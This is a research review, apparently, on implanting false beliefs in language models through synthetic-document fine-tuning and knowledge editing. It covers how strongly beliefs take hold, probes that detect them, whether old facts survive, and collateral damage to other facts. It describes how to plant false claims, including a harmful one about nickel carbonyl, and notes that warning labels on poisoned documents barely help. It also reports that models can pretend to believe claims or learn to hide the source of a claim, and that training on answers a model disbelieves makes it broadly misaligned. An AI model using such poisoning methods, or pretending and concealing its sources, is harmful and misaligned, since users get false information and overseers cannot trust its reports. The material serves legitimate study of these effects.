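Reasoning for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, barely changed the model's belief in implanted claims. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers, and tried four ways of making it reason for longer. The model switched between the true and false versions of a claim partway through at most 10% of responses. When it switched, it usually moved toward the truth on egregious claims and toward the falsehood on plausible ones. The researchers point out that current training may give models little practice in questioning what they take to be true, so a future model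 could do better with the same amount of reasoning.

Outside evidence had a much larger effect. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts, the trained models often gave up the false claim. But a search result supporting the false claim swayed the original model about as easily. The search test is therefore a poor measure of how well the training worked, since it mostly reflects how much models defer to an authoritative source.

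### Pretending, and training on documents marked as false

A model could pass many of these tests by playing along. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told the original model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions, but its score dropped when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. They then created situations in which the false answer would cause harm, so pretending conflicted with the model's training to avoid harm. For subtle falsehoods and recent events, the model told to pretend gave the false answer much less often than the model trained on documents.

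The researchers also trained a model to pretend that false claims were true without making it believe them. They used example conversations with a system prompt that identified the claims as false and told the model to act as if they were true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer asserted the claims. They suggest that the training had strengthened a role, and that the model's ordinary behaviour didn't change because it wasn't playing that role.

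A warning alone offered much less protection. In another version, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic text designed to make language models believe something false. A longer notice also listed the false parts, and a third attributed the document to "Makebelievistan". All three weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the other classes of claim. When asked, the model readily identified the marked documents as untrustworthy, but training on them still changed its answers.

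The loss function is a likely explanation. It rewards the model for predicting each token, and a short notice at the top is followed by hundreds of tokens that the model can only predict well by knowing the false account. The loss doesn't require the model to use that account only after a notice. For egregious claims, the model's existing knowledge may be strong enough that the model predicts text better by doing so, but this is speculation.

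Documents have a weaker effect when they consistently treat the claim as an error. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes an experiment with about 20,000 documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain claim and that the claim is false. After training, the model learned that Qwen3 was supposed to hold this belief, but it asserted the claim only some of the time. It generally did so more often when its system prompt identified it as Qwen3 rather than Claude.

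Training was less effective at making the model believe harmful false claims. One was that nickel carbonyl, a toxic compound, forms only in industrial conditions above 200°C, but it can form at room temperature. When the researchers put a sample of such documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model didn't adopt the false claim at all. They warn that the model may have read "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to imitate the Qwen3 in the documents. The harmful claims may also have been less plausible before training.

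Written reasoning seemed to slow the process here. Without it, the false belief appeared within 500 training steps, but with it the model took more than 3,000 steps to reach the same level of belief. This differs from the earlier results on thinking time, perhaps because these documents contained repeated statements that the claim was false and reasoning gave the model a chance to use them.

Teaching a model about synthetic document fine-tuning beforehand didn't protect it either. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an Anthropic blog post about the method before implanting the claims. It believed the claims as strongly as a model without this preparation. The original Llama also rated many of the training documents as obviously machine-written, but training on them still changed its answers.

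### What probes can and can't detect

The researchers first used a standard truth probe trained on true and false statements unrelated to the implanted claims. They counted a claim as implanted only if the probe labelled the false statement true and the original fact false. Claims introduced by either document training or prompting usually passed this test, except for the most egregious ones. Since prompted models often dropped their claims when challenged, passing is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

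Their second, adversarial probe was much better at detecting implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and collected another 20 facts that they did not implant. They then trained a linear probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe searches for any single direction in the model's activations that separates truth from falsehood, including falsehoods the model has just learned. It identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five recent events.

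Slocum and colleagues interpret a high error rate on such probes as a sign of genuine belief, and a low one as a sign that the model may "know" the claim is false even if its answers don't show it. But a probe can succeed by detecting any consistent difference between the two groups, including one that comes from the training text and is unrelated to belief. For instance, words expressing surprise were more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text. The researchers found that one probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed and partly to signs that it was hypothetical. A model could fully accept that bakers use 450°F, and a probe could still detect that it had learned this from documents that called it surprising.

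The researchers included the 20 implanted true facts to guard against this, since a probe that merely detected synthetic training would have labelled those false too. This rules out the simplest explanation, but the documents about false claims may still have differed from those about true ones, for example by describing more surprising events. When the researchers left the implanted true facts out of the probe's training, it caught more of the recent events but still missed some, along with every event after the cutoff.

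A miss is also hard to interpret for the events after the cutoff, because the model was never trained on the true account and so had no older answer for the probe to find. The three missed recent events are better evidence, because the training text did contain the true version. Even for those, the result shows only that one linear probe, trained on a few dozen topics, found no difference.

Sutradhar and Roger looked for a more specific sign of disbelief. They used a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, to translate activity in the model's middle layers into words. They then measured how strongly terms such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared as the model answered. In Qwen3-8B, these terms appeared for false claims the model hadn't been trained on and largely disappeared for a claim implanted by document training. A trace of surprising training text would be less likely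 to affect this measure than to affect the adversarial probe. However, a model could still represent a claim as doubtful without activating any of the listed words.

### Number and variety of documents

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 synthetic documents. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. By 10,000 documents, models gave the false answer to most direct questions about recent events and subtle falsehoods. Scores kept rising up to 40,000 documents for egregious claims and for the harder test that compared two complete worlds.

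The researchers also trained models on fewer different documents for the same number of steps, so the models saw each document more often. Substantial cuts did not weaken belief in the more plausible claims, but they did weaken belief in egregious ones. For one egregious claim, the score on direct questions fell from 80% with 40,000 documents to 50% with 2,000 documents that the model saw about 20 times each. This fits the toy model's prediction that varied text matters most when the old answer is strong.

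A separate experiment kept the number of texts at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts the researchers used to generate them. With the fewest prompts, all the texts were paraphrases of the original description. Greater variety hardly affected results on direct questions, but it led to much better results when the model had to reason from the claim or use it in another task. Paraphrases can teach the model to repeat the claim in many wordings, but they don't show what a recipe, a safety manual or an equipment budget would look like if the claim were true.

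The two experiments show that "variety" covers two separate things: the number of different documents, which affects how well an egregious claim takes hold, and the number of different kinds of document, which affects how widely the model uses a claim. Low variety might also explain some of the gap that Tian and Rizoiu found between answers and game choices, but they would need to vary it to find out.

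The content of the documents mattered more than their appearance. Removing contradictions and stating the claim more directly strengthened the model's belief considerably, while making the documents more realistic had much less effect. Citing real institutions, invented ones or none made no difference, although the results of Krasheninnikov and colleagues might suggest that a famous university would help. Their models had first learned from examples which documents were useful, whereas nothing in this fine-tuning rewarded the model for trusting one institution over another.

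Even a small LoRA update can make a model believe a false claim, though it takes more training than a larger one. The size of the update depends on its rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. Slocum and colleagues normally used rank 64. With rank 1, belief was much weaker after one pass through the documents but became strong after ten.

In tests on models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, belief in the false claims stayed level or grew with model size. Larger models probably hold the original facts more firmly, but they may also learn more from each document, which seems to have at least offset this. Only two of the six claims tested were egregious, so the result is weaker evidence about the hardest cases.

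### Prior probability as a predictor

The researchers sorted the claims into the four classes by how hard they expected each one to be to implant. They also tested two ways to predict success from the original model. For the first, they asked it to rate each claim from 1 (impossible) to 10 (true), but the ratings predicted success poorly. For the second, they gave it multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. This prior probability explained roughly 60% of the variation in success between the 24 claims on most tests (r² near 0.6).

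The probabilities may have worked better partly because they measure something closer to what training has to change. A rating requires the model to assess its own knowledge and express the result as a number, and the model may do both poorly. The probabilities come directly from the answers. They are still only a partial measure of prior probability, because they compare just two of the answers the model might produce.

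The correlation also overstates how well the prior predicts resistance, because the researchers predicted how strongly the model favoured the false answer after training, not how much training had changed that preference. A claim that the original model already favoured has a high prior and a high final score even if training does nothing. This strengthens the correlation without showing how much the model resists training.

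Measuring the change in probability instead creates a different problem, because a claim that starts near zero has more room to rise than one that starts at 0.5, which can gain at most another 0.5. Suppose training raises one false answer from a probability of 0.001 to 0.8 and another from 0.5 to 0.95. The first gained about 0.8 and the second only 0.45, so the less plausible claim seems easier to implant, even though its lower final probability suggests it is more resistant. Log-odds gains rank the two claims the same way as probability gains, at 8.3 and 2.9.

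A more informative measure would be how many documents each claim needs to reach a fixed level, such as a probability of 0.5 on questions that don't appear in the training text. The dose experiment comes close to measuring this and supports the same general conclusion, since egregious claims needed more documents than plausible ones. But it covered only four document counts, too few to show how quickly the requirement grows as a claim's prior probability falls.

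Prior probability probably can't explain everything. Two false answers to direct questions could start at the same low probability, even if one contradicts an isolated detail and the other contradicts a law that thousands of other facts depend on. We would expect the model to be more likely to reject the second when it has to criticise it.

### Belief in whatever the prompt contains

Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid training a separate model for every claim. They wrote documents about many false facts and trained Qwen3-8B on them, with the relevant fact in a special field of each prompt. They then filled the field with facts the model had never trained on. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source.

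Belief in these new facts rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1. Adding documents about the same facts helped less. In a smaller experiment with 40 training facts, the belief rate rose from 0.21 with one document per fact to 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. The model was learning a general habit of treating the contents of the field as its own knowledge, and a wide range of facts taught this better than many documents about a few.

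On questions about consequences and rough numerical estimates, this model came close to models trained on each claim separately, except for events after the cutoff. It did worse when the researchers challenged it. In one test, a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. In another, the researchers asked questions that assumed the true fact, such as which ferry offers the best view of New York's skyline when the prompt had placed the city in the Himalayas.

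Events after the cutoff were easy to implant by training on documents but hard to implant by this method. The model tended to name the prompt as its source, probably because it knew nothing else about the event. Because the model has no stored knowledge of such an event, no old answer competes with the new claim, but the model also has nothing to connect the claim to. Training on documents about the event provides those connections.

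The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. This raised the belief rate further but made the score harder to trust, since the model may have learned to hide its source without becoming more convinced. Many egregious facts remained hard to implant throughout. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and belief was lower on false facts from two public collections.

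This method trains the model to accept claims in general, but it adds no information about the particular claim to the weights and leaves the old fact unchanged. The model still reasoned from a false fact in most situations, but it defended the false fact less often. The advantage of per-claim training under challenge may therefore come from changing what the model stores about the subject.

### Whether more documents would overcome the remaining resistance

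Slocum and colleagues stopped at 40,000 documents, when egregious claims still failed some of the tests. More documents would probably have been enough for these claims to pass the tests that used direct questions, where scores were still rising and had already reached 80% for at least one egregious claim. It is less clear whether more documents would have been enough for the harder tests. Models still recognised some egregious claims as false when asked to criticise them, and rising scores on direct questions alone don't show that this would eventually stop.

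In the toy model, more training always makes the false answer more likely, but the amount needed can be so large that training could seem to have reached a limit. Suppose the old answer starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 and a question overlaps the training text by only 0.25. To bring that question to even odds, the log-odds for the false answer on the trained text must reach 27.6, which takes about 500 billion units of training. At an overlap of 0.5, it takes 5,000 units. Once the model has learned the trained text well, ten times as much training adds about 2.3 to the log-odds there and a quarter of that, 0.6, on the question with an overlap of 0.25. If the model gave the false answer to that question one time in ten, the extra training would raise that to one time in six.

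AdamW would make the real numbers less extreme, but the calculation suggests that adding more of the same documents is an inefficient way to implant an egregious claim, and that raising the overlap would help far more. For gravity, that would mean documents that apply the false law to orbits, tides and satellite launches, so that fewer of the model's other facts support the true one. At some point those documents would have to contradict each other or change much of the rest of physics. A false referendum result doesn't have this problem, because almost everything else the model knows can stay the same.

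Researchers could test this by training models on the same egregious claims, increasing either the number of documents or the range of consequences they cover, and then asking the models to find the error in a text that states the claim. If only the wider range made the models more likely to accept the claim, their resistance would come mainly from the facts around it, and the number of documents would be the wrong measure of how strong the training was.

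## Whether the old fact survives underneath the new one

A model trained to say that Lyon is the capital of France may have lost the link between France and Paris, or it may have kept that link and learned a stronger one to Lyon. In both cases the model can answer "Lyon" when a user asks for the capital, but in the second case it could start answering "Paris" again.

### Erased or outcompeted

The two possibilities lead to different predictions:

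| Test | If training erased the old fact | If the new answer outcompetes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions | The old answer appears no more often than other plausible errors | The old answer returns where the new one has not generalised |
| Probes | The activations no longer favor the old answer | The activations still favor the old answer |
| Later training on other material | If the new answer weakens, the model guesses | If the new answer weakens, the old one returns |

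None of these tests is decisive. A model that has lost the fact that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was French could still guess French from her name, so the return of the old answer doesn't prove that the original link survived. If the old answer doesn't return, that doesn't prove erasure either, because the update may have made the fact harder to reach. A model recalls a fact by adding up several contributions, so training could also remove some of them and leave others.

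With LoRA, the old fact always survives in a trivial sense, because removing the low-rank addition restores the original model. The useful question is whether the model still represents the old fact with the addition in place.

### Old answers after one update

Nguyen and colleagues updated Qwen-3-4B on three collections of facts and measured how often the model still gave the old answers to reworded prompts. They used four methods: ordinary LoRA; the editing method MEMIT; F-Learning, which first trains the model to forget the old answer and then teaches the new one; and their own method, CoRSA, a form of LoRA training with a different objective.

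| Method | Old answer, CounterFact | Old answer, zsRE | Old answer, MQuAKE | New answer, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9.81% | 6.80% | 3.57% | 25.3% |
| MEMIT | 8.58% | 8.32% | 5.50% | 27.0% |
| F-Learning | 7.07% | 5.57% | 1.20% | 28.7% |
| CoRSA | 1.28% | 2.21% | 0.03% | 39.7% |

Most old answers disappeared from the output, but on CounterFact the new answers usually didn't replace them. Although all four methods succeeded on 97–98% of the training prompts, about 65% of the replies to reworded prompts after LoRA and 59% after CoRSA gave neither the old answer nor the new one.

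The share of old answers that survived also depends on how many the model gave before the update. If Qwen originally gave only 32% of the CounterFact answers, as the unedited Llama-2 did in Ma and colleagues' tests, LoRA's 9.81% would mean that almost a third of its old answers survived.

CoRSA lowers the figure by including the old answer in the loss. To the ordinary loss, which covers only the new answer, it adds a second term, borrowed from a method for training models on preferences called direct preference optimisation:

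L = −log P(y⁺ | x) − λ log σ(β(m − m₀))

Here m is the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the old one, m₀ is the same margin in the original model, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The second term falls as m rises. With β set to 0.1, as it was here, the term still pushes about half as hard after m has risen by 10 as it did at the start, so it keeps widening the margin well after the model has switched to the new answer.

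CoRSA also uses sharpness-aware minimization. At each step, it finds the small change to the weights that would raise the loss most, then computes the update at those changed weights. This favors solutions that small later changes are less likely to disturb. When the two parts of the loss would move the weights in opposing directions, CoRSA removes the opposing components.

The researchers tested versions with each of these parts removed in turn, but scored them on how often they gave the new answer to reworded prompts, so the tests can't show which part suppresses the old answer. Most likely the preference term does, because only it refers to the old answer.

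A larger margin should also protect the update from later training. If γ is the margin after the update and later training changes the weights by Δ, the new answer stays ahead as long as

γ > −⟨∇m, Δ⟩ + (κ/2)‖Δ‖²

The first term on the right measures how directly the later training works against the update. The second grows with the size of the change and with κ, a limit on how sharply the margin can curve. CoRSA is designed to raise γ and reduce κ because a developer can't know in advance what later training will do.

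To test this, Nguyen and colleagues took models updated on CounterFact and trained them further on MQuAKE. They counted how often old answers that had seemed overwritten became active again:

| Model | CoRSA | MEMIT | F-Learning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.71% | 6.38% | 8.29% | 11.48% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 7.72% | 12.68% | 10.53% | 17.09% |

If the two tests counted the same prompts, Qwen gave more old answers after the second round of training than after the first, whichever method the researchers used. Even with CoRSA, the share of old answers rose from 1.28% to 7.72%. The methods had therefore probably suppressed at least some old facts without erasing them, though some of the returning answers could be guesses based on related knowledge.

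### Facts that disappear and come back

A model can stop giving most of its old answers and still contain the facts behind them. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) tracked 422 facts from the CounterFact dataset in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model that initially answered 87% of them correctly. They fine-tuned it on documents about 250 invented people, whose employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages they chose at random. The documents never mentioned the old facts, and no new answer began with the same token as a tracked old answer.

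Accuracy on the old facts rose slightly at first, then fell to 28% after 80 steps. The model could recall only 3% of the new facts by then, so it lost old answers before it had learned many new ones. As it learned the new facts, it regained some of the old ones without seeing them again, then began losing them again, but more slowly.

The researchers then tried to recover the old facts by changing the weights. They calculated the total change in each weight matrix in the model's layers since the start of fine-tuning. For each matrix, they found the single direction that accounted for the largest part of this change, about 15% of its squared size, and subtracted it. They repeated the experiment with little-known real products and their manufacturers as the new facts.

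| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, direction removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect on the old facts. Subtracting the main direction also lowered accuracy on the new facts, so it might just have returned the model to an earlier stage of training. To check, Palit and colleagues compared models with the same accuracy on the new facts. At 34% accuracy on the new facts about products, for example, the model recalled 88% of the old facts after the subtraction, compared with 73% in ordinary training.

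They explain the loss with a model much like the toy model used earlier. Each question has a key, made of a part μ shared with all other questions and a part e of its own:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

Any two keys then overlap by about α, so training on a new fact also moves the internal vectors of the old ones. To a good approximation, every old vector h moves at the rate

dh/dt = −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. Early in training these signals largely agree, because all the new answers come from a part of the vocabulary that the old answers don't use. The old vectors therefore move together toward the new answers. Each old answer loses to the new ones but mostly keeps its lead over the other old answers.

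The researchers saw this in a small transformer trained from scratch on invented biographies. At its worst point, the model answered only 12% of the old questions correctly. But for 86% of the old questions, it still ranked the right answer first among the answers used in the old facts.

The partial recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step that rescales each internal vector to a fixed length. When the shared shift is large, rescaling shrinks the part of the vector that distinguishes one fact from another. This helps at first, since the model's specific guesses about the new people are wrong. Once it has learned the right answers, the shift gets in their way. If s is the size of the shift and σ the size of the fact-specific part, the shift grows or shrinks according to the sign of

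σγ_shared − sγ_individual

Each γ measures how much its part of the vector favors the correct new answer over the model's current prediction. The second γ starts negative and becomes positive as the model learns the individual facts, and training then begins to undo the shift. With products, the shared part stays useful because the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer. This may be why the old facts about products never recovered during training.

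Training also changes the part of the vector specific to each old fact, and these changes accumulate. They explain the slow loss that follows the recovery, and subtracting the shared shift does not reverse them.

The new facts in these experiments didn't contradict any old ones. A conflicting update trains the model to give a new answer to the same question, so it probably does more damage to the fact-specific part than these updates did. But the result shows why the missing old answers in the CoRSA test aren't good evidence of erasure. Researchers could test whether those answers are also recoverable by subtracting the main direction after a conflicting update, as long as they again compared models that gave equally many correct new answers.

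### Whether later fine-tuning brings back the original

Later fine-tuning often removes an edit, but the original answer doesn't always return. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited several models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and an older method called MEND, then fine-tuned them on reasoning questions unrelated to the edits. Edits generally became weaker across 254 combinations of models, methods and settings. In one case, the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 fell from 93% to about 50% after LoRA training. The study's tables are inconsistent about which of two LoRA-type methods produced some results, so the general decline is more reliable than the exact figures.

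The definition of a failed edit depends on the dataset. For zsRE, an edit fails when the model no longer gives the new answer, whatever it gives instead. For CounterFact, an edit fails when the original answer is again at least as probable as the new one. This test compares only those two answers, so the model might still give a third.

The study lists three examples of edits that fine-tuning removed. One had changed the origin of the television programme *Savdhaan India* from India to Poland, and after fine-tuning the model answered "India" again. Another had changed Laurent Cars's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model answered "London". In the third, the model repeated a word from the question. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models often fall back on a common word of the same kind instead of the original answer. They inspected examples by hand and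 don't report how often this happens.

An answer of "London" might mean that the link to Paris was gone, or that the edit and the later training had together weakened it enough for London to become the stronger answer. The CoRSA experiment suggests that some original facts do return during later training, and Ma and colleagues saw them return in conversation without any further training.

The new answer can also become inaccessible without being erased. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the unedited layers, the edited weights stayed intact, but more edits failed than when they fine-tuned every layer. The rest of the network no longer used the edited weights in the same way.

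### Training on answers the model disbelieves

An old fact that survives may also affect how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. Earlier work found that fine-tuning a model on harmful material in a narrow area, such as bad medical advice, can make it broadly misaligned, so that it behaves harmfully in areas the training never covered. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning on false but harmless answers has the same effect, and whether the effect depends on how strongly the model disbelieves them.

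The researchers used questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. A model wrote wrong answers, then rewrote each one three times to make it more wrong. Another model rated the results from 1 to 10, and the researchers divided them into five levels. When the question was where to see the Eiffel Tower, the answer was Madrid at the first level, London at the third and floating in the Gulf of Mexico at the fifth. The researchers then used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.6-27B on the questions and answers, without the instructions that had produced the answers.

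They tested for misalignment with two sets of questions unrelated to the training data, one from Betley and colleagues (2025) and one from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. The share of misaligned replies was 4% after training on the least wrong mathematics answers and over 60% after training on the most wrong ones. In each of the four subjects, misalignment rose as the original model's belief in the training answers fell, with correlations stronger than 0.8 on the Betley questions and 0.7 on the other set. General knowledge declined little.

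The researchers also checked what the trained models made of new questions from the same subject, and three measures gave different results:

- In free answers, the model was about as wrong as its training data.
- In multiple-choice questions, with the true answer alongside one answer from each level of wrongness, it still gave the true answer a higher probability.
- A truth probe found it harder to tell the true answer from false ones of the kind used in training, especially at the higher levels.

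Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement internal inconsistency and suggest that it causes the misalignment. The measures may differ partly because they test different things. The free answers have the same format as the training data, but the multiple-choice questions don't, so the model can still give the old answer to them, as it can with other untrained wordings. The probe measures activity inside the network, and training on thousands of confident false answers might change that activity without making the model treat each answer as true in other contexts.

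The probe results also raise a problem for their explanation. Misalignment rose in this experiment as the probe became worse at separating truth from falsehood, but in their next experiment it rose as the probe became better at it. The researchers don't reconcile these results. One possible reason is that training on many unrelated falsehoods teaches a general habit of answering wrongly, while training on one false fact mostly changes what the model represents about that fact.

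### Surviving belief in a single fact

The second experiment is closer to an ordinary knowledge update. The researchers began with 20 facts and kept the 12 that the original model clearly believed according to the probe, including the result of the Brexit referendum and the legalisation of cannabis in Germany. The other eight concerned events after the model's training cutoff, so there was no old belief to replace.

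For each fact, they generated answers to 120 questions on related subjects. To produce the answers about Brexit, they told a model to answer questions about Britain and the EU incorrectly, to base its answers on the claim that Remain had won by 52% to 48%, and never to admit that the claim was false. They discarded answers that hinted at the truth, then trained Qwen3.6-27B on the questions and remaining answers, without the instruction.

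Afterwards every model asserted its false fact on new questions. The researchers used the probe to measure how much belief in the true one survived:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated prompts

A positive value means the probe still scores the truth higher than the claim the model now makes. Models with more surviving belief gave more misaligned replies, with a correlation of 0.96 on the Betley questions and 0.77 on the other set. The false claim about Pluto was an exception, producing more misalignment than its surviving belief would predict.

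The researchers then taught the same false facts without telling the answer-writing model to be wrong. They gave it a coherent account of a world where the claim was true, including its consequences, and told it that it knew the claim was true. They again removed these instructions before training. The resulting answers caused less misalignment than the earlier ones for all 12 facts on the Betley questions and for 11 on the other set, where the two versions tied on a claim about mitochondria. The difference was large for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, but close to zero for several recent events.

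Most models trained on the coherent-world answers had a surviving belief below zero, meaning the probe scored the false fact higher than the true one. This still doesn't show that the true fact was gone, because the measure, like the margin between two output probabilities, only shows which fact scores higher.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think that a model becomes misaligned when it has to assert something it still represents as false. Training text may also teach a model what kind of speaker it is imitating. The answers look like those of someone who confidently states falsehoods if the model still represents Leave as the winner, but they look honest if it has come to represent Remain as the winner. Projections of the models' activity in the first experiment fit either account, since the traits that rose most with wrongness were dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism.

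Screening the training data did not reveal which version would do more harm. Two content filters flagged at most about 2% of any set of false answers, but at least three-quarters of the openly harmful advice used for comparison. A simple classifier told the two versions apart by their wording with 89% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 60% on a fact it had not been trained on, where guessing would give 50%.

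### What a correlation over 12 facts can show

A correlation based on only 12 facts is imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% range for a correlation of 0.77 is about 0.35 to 0.93, so the true relationship could be modest or very strong. For 0.96, the range is about 0.86 to 0.99. The study elsewhere gives 0.96 as the figure without Pluto, so it may be based on 11 facts, and leaving out the point that fits worst makes a relationship look stronger. These ranges also treat the facts as a random sample, but the researchers chose them because the model believed them strongly.

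The relationship is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the correlation can't show that surviving belief causes misalignment, because the facts differ in other ways. For example, it may be harder to make a model believe a claim that contradicts basic science, and asserting that claim may also be more obviously dishonest. The claim would then produce both high surviving belief and high misalignment, even if neither affected the other. With so few facts, it would be hard to separate the effect of surviving belief from the effects of the original belief, the subject and how absurd the claim is.

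Comparing the two ways of teaching each fact removes many of these differences. All 12 facts pointed the same way on the Betley questions, which would happen only about once in 2,000 tries if the method made no difference. This is good evidence that the choice of training answers affects misalignment. It is weaker evidence that surviving belief in the old fact is the reason, since the two sets of answers also differed in wording. For all seven facts the researchers examined, the answers written under the instruction to be wrong scored higher on a measure of sycophancy.

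Surviving belief also can't fully explain the misalignment, because among models with the same surviving belief, those trained on the coherent-world answers tended to be less misaligned. A stronger test would change surviving belief without changing the training answers, for example by first training the model on documents that support the false fact. The study used only LoRA on questions and answers, so it did not test whether training on the much larger sets of documents used to implant false beliefs would reduce misalignment further.

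## Damage to other facts when one fact is changed

Training a model to say that Lyon is the capital of France can also change its answers about the Eiffel Tower, the largest city in France or the capital of Belgium. A few changes to other answers are wanted, because a model that says Lyon is the capital should also say the French parliament is there. The rest are collateral damage, which means wrong answers to questions that the model used to get right and whose answers don't depend on which city is the capital of France.

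### Why a change spreads

A network stores its facts in shared weights, so training on one question also changes the scores for others. In the toy model, how much they change depends on how much the questions' keys overlap. This overlap usefully raises the score of "Lyon" for a new wording of the question about the capital, but also for questions where the answer should still be "Paris".

Suppose a developer trains the model until "Lyon" reaches even odds on an untrained wording with an overlap of 0.5. This raises the log-odds of "Lyon" by 18.4 on the trained wording. It also raises them by 3.7 on a question about the largest city in France, which has an overlap of only 0.2, so the model switches to "Lyon" there if "Paris" led by less than about 40 to 1. Teaching the birthplace of an invented person equally well raises the log-odds by only 9.2 on the trained wording. The answer to a question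 with an overlap of 0.2 then changes only if the right answer led by less than about 6 to 1. Replacing an established fact therefore does more damage to other facts than adding a new one, even if the model learns both equally well.

Varying the wording doesn't reduce the damage to other facts. Ten wordings reach the target with far less training than one, but if each overlaps the question about the largest city by 0.2, their combined effect on that question is still 3.7.

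The best evidence that overlap matters in real models comes from an experiment that added new facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, 2026) trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable.

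When a model forgets existing facts after learning new ones, it might have run out of capacity, it might have learned to answer whether or not it knows, or the new facts might have interfered with similar old ones. One experiment tested these explanations using made-up entities with two kinds of name. Some looked real, such as Bergadena, a supposed city in Greece, and others were random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb42. Learning the realistic names made the model forget existing facts, and the forgetting increased sharply with the number of names. With the random identifiers, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. A lack of capacity or a habit of answering everything should have caused forgetting with both kinds of name, so interference fits best.

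### Changes that should follow from an update

Researchers who edit models usually test for side effects by asking the model about facts that should stay the same. Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Editing the Mind of Giants*, call the preservation of these facts locality and point out that the usual tests miss many side effects. For example, after an edit that changes the Louvre's location from Paris to London, a model may become more likely to mention Big Ben when it discusses the Louvre. They class this as unintended, but text about a museum in London might well mention Big Ben, so it isn't always obvious which changes are damage.

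In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tried to use logical rules to determine which other facts should change after an edit. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, pairs each edit with questions whose answers should change and questions whose answers shouldn't. One edit adds Nicholas Carminowe as a sibling of the musician Prince. The model should then also name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, because Prince founded it. But it should still name Tyka Nelson as Prince's sibling and give the same answer about his mother.

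The researchers tested only successful edits and only questions the model could answer beforehand. Average scores for the editing methods ROME, MEMIT and MEND ranged from 38% to 66% across the models and sets of facts. The methods often damaged even other facts about the same subject. After editing, GPT-2 XL still correctly answered only 34–39% of questions about unrelated properties of the edited subject, such as Prince's mother. ROME and MEMIT change what the model retrieves at the subject's name, which may explain this damage.

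Cohen and colleagues examined 200 cases in each of three models where a ROME edit failed to produce an expected change. The model had kept its original answer in only 20–27% of these cases. In the rest, it declined to answer or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer.

Ma and colleagues saw similar confusion in the conversations they used to test whether edits would revert. After a single edit to Llama-2-7B-chat, 78% of the conversations contained obvious fabrications on related topics, including claims that the United Kingdom borders China and that the actress Ellie Kemper is a fictional character. An unedited model of that age and size also produces fabrications, so the edit can't have caused all of them.

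These models are old, and the edits are targeted changes rather than ordinary training. RippleEdits also tests only facts within two steps of the edited one. Cohen and colleagues note that changing the capital of France shouldn't affect the population of Poland, but their benchmark doesn't test for such distant effects.

### Measuring damage further away

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, looked for damage much further from the updated facts. They built FACTPROP, a graph of 100,015 entities joined by 432,562 facts. A language model proposed the facts and wrote a question for each, and the researchers kept only facts that they could verify in Wikidata. They also removed questions with several valid answers, such as who someone's children are, so that a changed answer would be wrong.

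Two facts are neighbours in this graph if they share an entity. Each update replaced one true answer with a plausible false one, such as Lyon for the capital of France. The training set contained 150 questions teaching the false answer, 400 questions about distant facts and 100 from outside the graph. Training used LoRA and ran for up to eight passes, so the false answer could appear up to 1,200 times.

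The researchers then tested up to 30 facts at each distance from one to five steps. They counted only facts that the model had answered correctly before the update, and used exactly the same question both times. The flip rate at distance d is

FR(d) = (facts now answered wrongly) / (facts answered correctly before)

Across all distances and updates, 36% of nearly 139,000 pairs of an updated fact and a tested fact flipped:

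| Model | Pairs tested | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 28,267 | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38,177 | 52.4% |
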